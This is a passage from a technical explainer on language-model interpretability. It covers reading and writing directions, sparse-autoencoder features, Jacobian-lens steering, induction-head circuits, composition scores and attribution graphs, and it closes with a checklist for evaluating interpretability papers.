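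The same criticism applies to a later extension. Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, represent concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", as vectors, and test the theory on more than 900 concepts. One prediction is that the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" is perpendicular to the vector for "animal". As a comparison, one can replace "animal" with a random vector $r$, and the result is clearly not perpendicular. But Lee and colleagues point out that this is nearly automatic:

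$$(v_{\text{mammal}} - r)^T r \approx -\lVert r\rVert^2,$$

because $v_{\text{mammal}}^T r$ is close to zero for almost any random vector.

These objections weaken the evidence that this particular inner product captures the structure of concepts. They don't affect the theorem, which assumes that such an inner product exists, or the need for some conversion between reading and writing directions. The overlap between related concepts is better evidence than the near-zero values, since random directions wouldn't produce it. It would also be useful to compare the side effects of steering with $\gamma_W$ and with its converted version, both scaled to have the same effect on the target concept.

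### Moving the account to earlier layers

The theory covers only the final vector, because its formula goes directly from that vector to the next word, with no further layers in between. Lee and colleagues warn against using the theory to justify claims about earlier layers. Separate empirical evidence supports linear directions in those layers, and in some studies of sentiment and detoxification, probing and steering worked best in the middle layers.

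Nguyen and Leng propose a method that works at any layer. They also object to the use of single-token pairs. No pair of tokens captures truthfulness, and the pair "king" and "queen" could equally represent a change from words starting with k to words starting with q. Their method uses pairs of contrasting prompts and proceeds as follows:

1. Record the activations for both prompts in each pair at the chosen layer and subtract them to get a difference $\delta_i$.
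2. Divide each difference by its length $\lVert \Psi\delta_i\rVert$, where $\Psi$ is either the identity or $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{1/2}$.
3. Add the results to get the concept's direction, $\sum_i \delta_i / \lVert\Psi\delta_i\rVert$.

With the second choice of $\Psi$, the length measures how much the difference would spread the logits if we added it to the final vector. With either choice, the result is a weighted sum of activation differences, so it is a writing direction, and $\Psi$ changes only the weight of each pair. Nguyen and Leng report good results for both monitoring and steering in LLaMA models, but the final layer's geometry may not be meaningful in the middle of the network, where concepts may lie along other directions.

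*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) extends the use of reading directions from single attributes to concepts. It defines an object as having an attribute when the dot product of the object's vector with the attribute's direction exceeds a threshold. A concept such as "bird" is then the region where several such conditions hold. The construction starts from coordinates in which the causal inner product is Euclidean, so one vector can serve as both a reading and a writing direction, whereas the two would have to be separate in the model's original coordinates.

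### Encoder rows and decoder columns

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of features. In a common design,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}f + b_{dec}.$$

Each row of $W_{enc}$ is a reading direction that determines how active a feature is, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is the writing direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. In the two-concept example, the encoder rows (1, −1) and (0, 1) and the decoder columns (1, 0) and (1, 1) reconstruct every activation with nonnegative $a$ and $b$.

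Confusing the two matrices causes the same errors as before. If $a = 0$ and $b = 3$, the activation is (3, 3). The encoder correctly gives 0 for the first feature, but the dot product with the first decoder column is 3. Steering should use the decoder column, because increasing a feature's activation adds more of that column to the residual stream. For example, Lee and colleagues describe how researchers made Claude 3 Sonnet write about the Golden Gate Bridge by increasing the activation of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature.

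Real dictionaries usually have more features than the residual stream has dimensions. The product $W_{enc}W_{dec}$ has rank at most $d$, the dimension of the residual stream, so it can't be the identity, and the encoder can't separate all the features perfectly. Adding one decoder column to the activation also changes the pre-activations of other features, and some of them may switch on at a high steering strength. Running the encoder on the steered activation shows which ones do.

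As with ReLU neurons, the size of a feature's activation is arbitrary, because we can scale up an encoder row and its bias and scale down the decoder column to match. To compare activations across features, we can multiply each one by the length of its decoder column.

Probes are best compared with a dictionary's encoder rows, and steering vectors with its decoder columns. The dot product of a later feature's encoder row with an earlier feature's decoder column measures the direct connection between the two features.

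### Steering with Jacobian lens vectors

The Jacobian lens scores each token $t$ by the dot product of an activation with a lens vector $v_t$, so these vectors are reading directions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also adds these vectors to activations as steering vectors.

Adding $\alpha v_t$ raises token $t$'s score by $\alpha\lVert v_t\rVert^2$, more than any other vector of the same length would. It also changes the score of every other token $s$ by $\alpha\, v_s^T v_t$. With the lens vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1), adding the first vector raises the first token's score by 2 and lowers the second token's score by 1, as in the first example.

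This kind of steering works. In one experiment, researchers told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report any thought it detected. They then added the lens vector for one word throughout the user's message. The model named the word in most trials. When they added the vector for "lightning", the word appeared where the model reported the thought and not earlier in its answer.

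The swap between two concepts uses the pseudo-inverse to allow for overlap between their lens vectors. Suppose an activation is exactly $v_s$. If $v_s$ and $v_t$ overlap, token $t$ also gets a nonzero score, although the activation contains none of $v_t$. The pseudo-inverse gives the amounts $c = (1, 0)$ instead. Exchanging the amounts $c_s$ and $c_t$ then changes the activation by

$$h' - h = (c_t - c_s)(v_s - v_t).$$

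A swap always moves the activation along the difference between two lens vectors. Anything both vectors share, such as a general tendency to name a sport, cancels out. This may be one reason swaps can replace one answer with another so precisely.

The pseudo-inverse corrects only for the overlap between the two chosen vectors. A third concept's lens vector may also overlap with them, so the swap can change that concept's score. This may be why swapping France for China in *JLence* also affected Germany.

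A swap exactly exchanges the two scores only if the lens vectors have the same length. For example, with the activation (3, 1) and the lens vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1), the amounts are 3 and 4 and the scores are 2 and 1. Exchanging the amounts gives (4, −1), with scores of 5 and −1. The first score was already higher, and the swap widens the gap. Rescaling the lens vectors to equal length before the swap prevents this.

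A successful swap shows that later layers respond to the difference between the lens vectors in a way that changes the answer. This is evidence that the lens reads something the model uses, but it doesn't show that the model writes the concept along $v_t$. Adding any vector that has a positive dot product with a reading direction raises that direction's score, so many different vectors could produce the same change.

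The paper's measurements suggest that the model's writing directions are quite different from the lens vectors. The paper's concept vectors come from average activations, so they are closer to writing directions. The J-space part held only 6–7% of their variance, so the best nonnegative combination of 16 lens vectors that the researchers found had a cosine of only about 0.25 with a typical concept vector. Part of the remaining variance may be unrelated to the concept, since average activations also pick up other differences between prompts.

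### Choosing a direction by purpose

The best direction depends on what it is for:

| Purpose | Direction to use | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| detect a concept in text like the training data | logistic or covariance-corrected probe | accuracy on held-out text |
| detect it in different kinds of text | both a probe and a difference of means | accuracy when correlated concepts change |
| change a concept | difference of means or decoder column | unrelated outputs, and a random vector of the same length |
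| change the next word at the final layer | converted unembedding difference, $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\gamma_W$ | odds of words that differ in other concepts |
| remove a concept | a reading direction to measure it and a writing direction to subtract it | whether a newly trained probe still finds it |
| find out what an activation may make the model say | Jacobian lens vector | the same readout on unrelated text |

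For several concepts, we can make a table of the dot products of each reading direction with each writing direction. The diagonal shows how strongly each writing direction changes its own concept, and the other entries show its side effects on the other concepts, as measured by their probes. In the two-concept example, the correct directions give 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Using the reading directions for writing as well gives 2 and 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. The table covers only the concepts we included and the layer where we add the vectors, so we still have to run the model to see how later layers respond.

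## Checking a whole circuit explanation

A circuit explanation links quantities from several spaces, such as a vector that one head writes, an attention score in another head and a change in the logits. An error in any link can invalidate the whole explanation. The induction head is a good first example because it appears in models with two attention layers and no MLPs, and its explanation has only four links.

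An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again, the head predicts "Sally". Elhage and colleagues found several such heads in the second layer of a two-layer model. These heads rely on a head in the first layer to give each position information about the token before it, which lets them find the token after "Aunt".

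### The four links of an induction head

Suppose a model has tokens A, B and C, no normalisation, and a residual stream with nine coordinates in three blocks. The embedding writes the current token into the first block. The first head attends to the previous position and copies the token there into the second block. The second head, the induction head, writes its prediction into the third block, which the unembedding reads. The input is a start token, whose embedding is zero, followed by "A B C A".

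If $x_j$ is the embedding at position $j$ and $o_j$ is what the first head adds there, the second head's attention score splits into four terms:

$$(x_i+o_i)^T W_{QK}^{(2)}(x_j+o_j) = x_i^T W_{QK}^{(2)} x_j + o_i^T W_{QK}^{(2)} x_j + x_i^T W_{QK}^{(2)} o_j + o_i^T W_{QK}^{(2)} o_j.$$

Induction uses the third term, in which the query comes from the current token and the key from the first head's output. In the example, this term is 4 when the two tokens match and 0 otherwise, and the other three terms are zero. The final A therefore gives 93% of its attention to B, the only position whose second block contains A.

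| Link | Spaces | Product | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous-token head writes at the next position | token space to the residual stream | $W_{OV}^{(1)}W_E$ | B's position receives "A" |
| The second head's key reads that output | token space to the second head's key space | $W_K^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)}W_E$ | B's key contains "A" |
| The query matches the key | two tokens to one attention score | $W_E^T W_{QK}^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)}W_E$ | 4 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere |
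| The OV circuit raises the copied token's logit | token space to logit space | $W_U W_{OV}^{(2)}W_E$ | B's logit rises by 0.93 |

Each link needs its own evidence. For the first link, Elhage and colleagues show that the first-layer head attends mainly to the previous token, and to a lesser extent to the current token and the one two back. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) averages the attention weight on the previous position over random tokens, so that the meaning of the text can't affect the result. But an attention pattern shows only where a head reads, so showing that the head passes on the token's identity also requires examining $W_{OV}^{(1)}$.

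The evidence for the second link is a composition score, explained below. For the third and fourth links, Elhage and colleagues used the same eigenvalue test as for copying. The tables for both links had mostly positive eigenvalues for every induction head. The researchers had selected these heads for their strong connection to the previous-token head, but this didn't guarantee the result, because a strong connection could just as well have had negative eigenvalues. Subtracting each row's average from the third link's table before computing the eigenvalues would improve the test, because that average affects the eigenvalues but not the softmax output.

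Elhage and colleagues also tested the whole circuit on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy, so they weren't relying on familiar word pairs. This is strong evidence about what the heads do, but weaker evidence about how they do it. They note that a model that stores position vectors in its residual stream can implement induction with a second algorithm. The two algorithms could produce the same attention pattern, so telling them apart requires evidence for the second and third links.

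The most direct test of those links would be to remove the first head's output only from the input to the second head's keys. In the example, this makes every score zero, so all five positions get equal weight. The logits of A, B and C become 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and the model no longer predicts B. Elhage and colleagues report an ablation of a different connection, through the second head's values. They fixed all the attention patterns, controlled which head outputs later heads could read, and found that this connection mattered little in their model. They mention that variants of the method could isolate connections through queries and keys.

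### Virtual weights and composition scores

Virtual weights, the products of later input matrices and earlier output matrices, can connect two attention heads in three ways, even when other layers lie in between:

| Type | What the earlier head changes | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | the later head's queries, so where it attends from a given position | $W_{QK}^{(2)T}W_{OV}^{(1)}$ |
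| K-composition | the later head's keys, so which positions attract its attention | $W_{QK}^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)}$ |
| V-composition | the later head's values, so what it moves | $W_{OV}^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)}$ |

With fixed attention patterns, V-composition acts like an additional head with the pattern $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$ and the matrix $W_{OV}^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)}$. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. Q- and K-composition can't be reduced to a single head in this way because they change the attention pattern.

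The composition score summarises the size of a connection in one number. For K-composition it is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert_F},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The other two scores use the other products. Unrelated matrices also get a positive score, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the average for random matrices of the same shapes. For matrices with random orientations, the typical score is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.036 at a width of 768. In the nine-dimensional example, the baseline is 0.33 and the two heads score 0.58.

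*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks K-composition scores through training. In later stages, the scores between the induction heads and first-layer heads outside the circuit fall, which suggests that the induction heads' connection to the first layer becomes more selective.

The original figure of composition scores was wrong. To save time, the software moved a matrix from one end of a product to the other, which preserves the trace and the nonzero eigenvalues but not the Frobenius norm. For example, a column (1, 0) times a row (0, 1) gives a 2 × 2 matrix with norm 1, but the row times the column gives 0. Instead of the norm of $W_Q^{(2)T}W_K^{(2)}W_O^{(1)}W_V^{(1)}$, the software computed the norm of a product such as

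$$W_K^{(2)}W_O^{(1)}W_V^{(1)}W_Q^{(2)T}.$$

The matrix shapes fit, but the entries of $W_V^{(1)}W_Q^{(2)T}$ are dot products between two sets of reading directions, which the model never computes. Labelling the matrices would have shown the error.

The wrong score was large when the induction head's query read the same information that the previous-token head had copied. Induction requires this, so the original figure showed the induction circuit clearly and hid other connections. In the corrected figure, K-composition with the previous-token head is still important, so the main explanation still holds. But two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens, which makes the model less simple than the original figure showed.

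*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) identifies further problems with the score. A few directions with large singular values can dominate it. Stretching the residual stream can also change it, although the rotations that a model with normalisation allows do not. Standard weight preprocessing that leaves the model's output the same still changed the score substantially.

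They propose measuring how much two subspaces overlap, regardless of the size of the weights:

$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos^2\theta_i,$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between the subspaces and $m$ is their dimension. For two heads in GPT-2 small, this projection kernel ranges from 0 to 64, and random subspaces average about 5.3. In a two-layer attention-only model, it was high for both pairs formed by the two main previous-token heads and the top induction head. The composition score was high for only one of these pairs.

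In GPT-2 small, the two measures had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 across all pairs of heads. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations were −0.25 to 0.19. Selecting pairs this way alone lowers the correlation, but the disagreement still matters because researchers usually look at the top pairs. For K-composition, the projection kernel uses $W_O^{(1)}$ and $W_K^{(2)}$ but not $W_V^{(1)}$ or $W_Q^{(2)}$. It can therefore support the second link of the induction circuit but can't show that the query matches the key.

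### Inputs that the model never produces

Suppose we add a tenth coordinate to the example that is zero in every vector the model produces. Another first-layer head reads only this coordinate and would write "A" into the second block if the coordinate were nonzero. Its K-composition score with the induction head is 0.58, the same as for the real previous-token head, even though its output is always zero. Large weights on unused directions can also hide a real connection, because they increase the norms in the score's denominator.

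*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about weights in general. Weights that read from a subspace perpendicular to the activations on a given input have no effect when the model processes that input. The unused part of the stream may be large, since *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) finds that attention outputs occupy a low-dimensional subspace.

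One solution is to measure the connection on actual activations:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(x_i^T\,W_{QK}^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)}\,x_k\big)^2\Big],$$

where the average runs over pairs of positions in real text. This is the mean squared size of one term in the attention score, before weighting by the first head's attention. It is zero for the head that reads the unused coordinate, and changes of coordinates cancel in it. Subtracting each query's average over the source positions first would remove contributions that the softmax ignores. The result depends on the text, so a connection that matters only in computer code would seem weak in a sample of novels.

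Weight-based scores are still useful for finding candidates. *Talking Heads* (2024) splits the composition score by singular direction and uses the split score to recover a known GPT-2 circuit from the weights alone. It then finds new connections to a head in another circuit and investigates what they do by running the model on ordinary text and intervening on it.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph extends this kind of analysis from two heads to a whole model processing one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) introduced Anthropic's version. It replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the MLP outputs using features, most of which are inactive on any given input. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

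The graph's nodes are active features, token embeddings, output logits and error terms. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\sum_{\ell} r_t^T J_\ell\, v_{s,\ell},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $v_{s,\ell}$ is what it writes at layer $\ell$, and $r_t$ is the reading direction of $t$. The matrix $J_\ell$ carries the written vector to the layer and position of $t$. Unlike the Jacobian lens, it belongs to a single prompt. It also includes only paths through residual connections and attention heads, with attention patterns and normalisation divisors fixed.

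Suppose $s$ has an activation of 2 and writes (0, 1), and $t$ reads with (1, 3). If both features are at the same position and no attention is involved, the edge is 2 × 3 = 6. If they are at different positions, joined only by a head that has an attention weight of 0.5 and swaps the two coordinates, (0, 1) arrives as (0.5, 0) and the edge is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

The formula correctly pairs a writing direction with a reading direction. But edges into different features aren't directly comparable, because the scale of each feature's activation is arbitrary. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rescale the edges into each node to add up to 1 before computing a feature's total influence.

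Error terms supply whatever the features fail to reconstruct, so the graph reproduces the model's output exactly. This match isn't evidence for the features, since error terms would make any set of features match. These measurements are more informative:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error of MLP outputs, 18-layer model | about 11.5% |
| Reconstruction error of MLP outputs, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
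| Same top next token without error terms, 18-layer model | 50% of prompts |
| Direction of a perturbation's effect one layer later | cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the real effect |
| Graph influence against the measured effect of one feature on another | rank correlation of 0.72 |

The 50% comes from prompts that the original model completes correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it excludes the easiest predictions. Agreement on perturbations gets much worse over more layers, especially on the size of the effect. The researchers suspect this is partly because the normalisation divisor's response is missing. In one representative graph, 61% of the influence on the output came from the token embeddings and the rest from error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the embeddings' share fell to 37%.

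These results support using the graphs to suggest mechanisms, which Ameisen and colleagues then test by changing features in the original model. The tests are fairly coarse because the researchers usually change several related features together and choose the layer where the change has the largest effect. A successful test therefore supports the group of features more than any single edge.

The problem of unused connections returns when researchers look for edges that hold across all prompts. The virtual weight $V_{ij}$ between two features can be large even if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply it by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

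$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

This correction made the strongest connections of an example feature much easier to interpret, but some extremely small virtual weights then rank highly because their features are often active together. It also misses inhibition. If feature $i$ always prevents feature $j$ from activating, the two are never active together, so the corrected weight is zero.

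### Recovering the attention scores

A graph that holds attention patterns fixed leaves out a large part of the induction circuit. On the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the original graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that "Sally" features on the earlier token raise the logit of "Sally". This effect corresponds to the fourth link. The graph doesn't show why the heads attended to "Sally", so it omits the match between query and key.

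Kamath and colleagues fill this gap with their feature pairs for attention scores, and also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge. On the same prompt, they found two steps:

1. Some heads carry information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where a feature represents that the last token was "Aunt". Their scores come mainly from a "first name" feature in the query and a "title preceding name" feature in the key.
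2. Other heads attend from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally". Their scores favour names in general, and names of aunts and uncles in particular.

To test the second step, the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only from the attention-score computation of the relevant heads. Haiku then predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". This is strong evidence because the intervention changes the keys but not the values the heads copy. The effect required intervening on about 3–10% of the model's heads. When the researchers fixed the attention patterns of all other heads, fewer than half as many were enough, so other heads probably compensate for the intervention.

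The account is incomplete because it explains attention scores but not how positions compete in the softmax. It also ignores positional information, which may help a previous-token head choose between several names. In a separate multiple-choice example, error terms hid how the model worked out the correct answer.

The formula for each head's contribution has another weakness:

$$a_s a_t\,\big(v_t^T W_{OV}^h v_s\big)\,A^h.$$

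Here $v_s$ and $v_t$ are both writing directions, taken from the decoder of a sparse autoencoder. In the two-concept example from the previous section, where the decoder columns are (1, 0) and (1, 1), a head that writes (1, 1) adds only the second feature. But if the first feature is also active, the formula attributes it partly to the head, because (1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1. Using the first encoder row, (1, −1), would give 0. Kamath and colleagues deliberately ignore the encoders, treating them only as a tool for inferring activations. It isn't clear how much this affects their results.

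Fixed attention patterns remain common in newer work. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses them to study Gemma-3-4b-it, for example. Other researchers try to make attention easier to trace:

- *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further to use fewer attention connections. Accounting for 90% of the attribution then takes 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. The resulting graphs describe the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.
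- *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces an attention layer with a large number of heads that each write along a single direction, with only a few active at a time.
- *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* looks for low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a pair of tokens, using one run of the original model.

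Bushnaq and colleagues instead split the model's own weight matrices into rank-one pieces, trained so that those unimportant for an input can be removed in any combination. Their method searches for the most damaging combination of removals. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and found that pieces of attention layers typically span several heads. They report in *linkpost interpreting language model parameters* that this worst-case search seemed important for identifying which parts of a graph matter. A circuit that survives only one kind of removal may therefore be less faithful than it looks.

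### A checklist for judging a paper

- **Does the paper label each quantity?** It should give the space, layer, position and role. If it doesn't, two papers can use the same name for different measurements. For example, the "induction score" in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures attention to the earlier copy of the current token, while other papers measure attention to the token after it. Switching between the two changed the classification of about 13% of heads.

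- **Does it justify each projection?** The matrix that translates a vector into words or scores should suit the vector's role and layer. When it doesn't, $W_E$ and $W_U$ may give different but equally convincing word lists, or random vectors may produce lists that look just as meaningful.

- **Do the conclusions survive harmless changes of coordinates?** One can merge the gains into the weights, rotate the residual stream or rescale a head's values, then repeat the analysis. If the result depends on an arbitrary choice, the ranking of heads or features changes while the model's outputs stay the same.

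- **Does the intervention act in the space that the claim is about?** A claim about why a head attends somewhere requires a change to its queries or keys, while a claim about what it moves requires a change to its values with the attention pattern fixed. If the explanation names the wrong link, deleting the whole head may change the prediction as expected while the narrower change does nothing.
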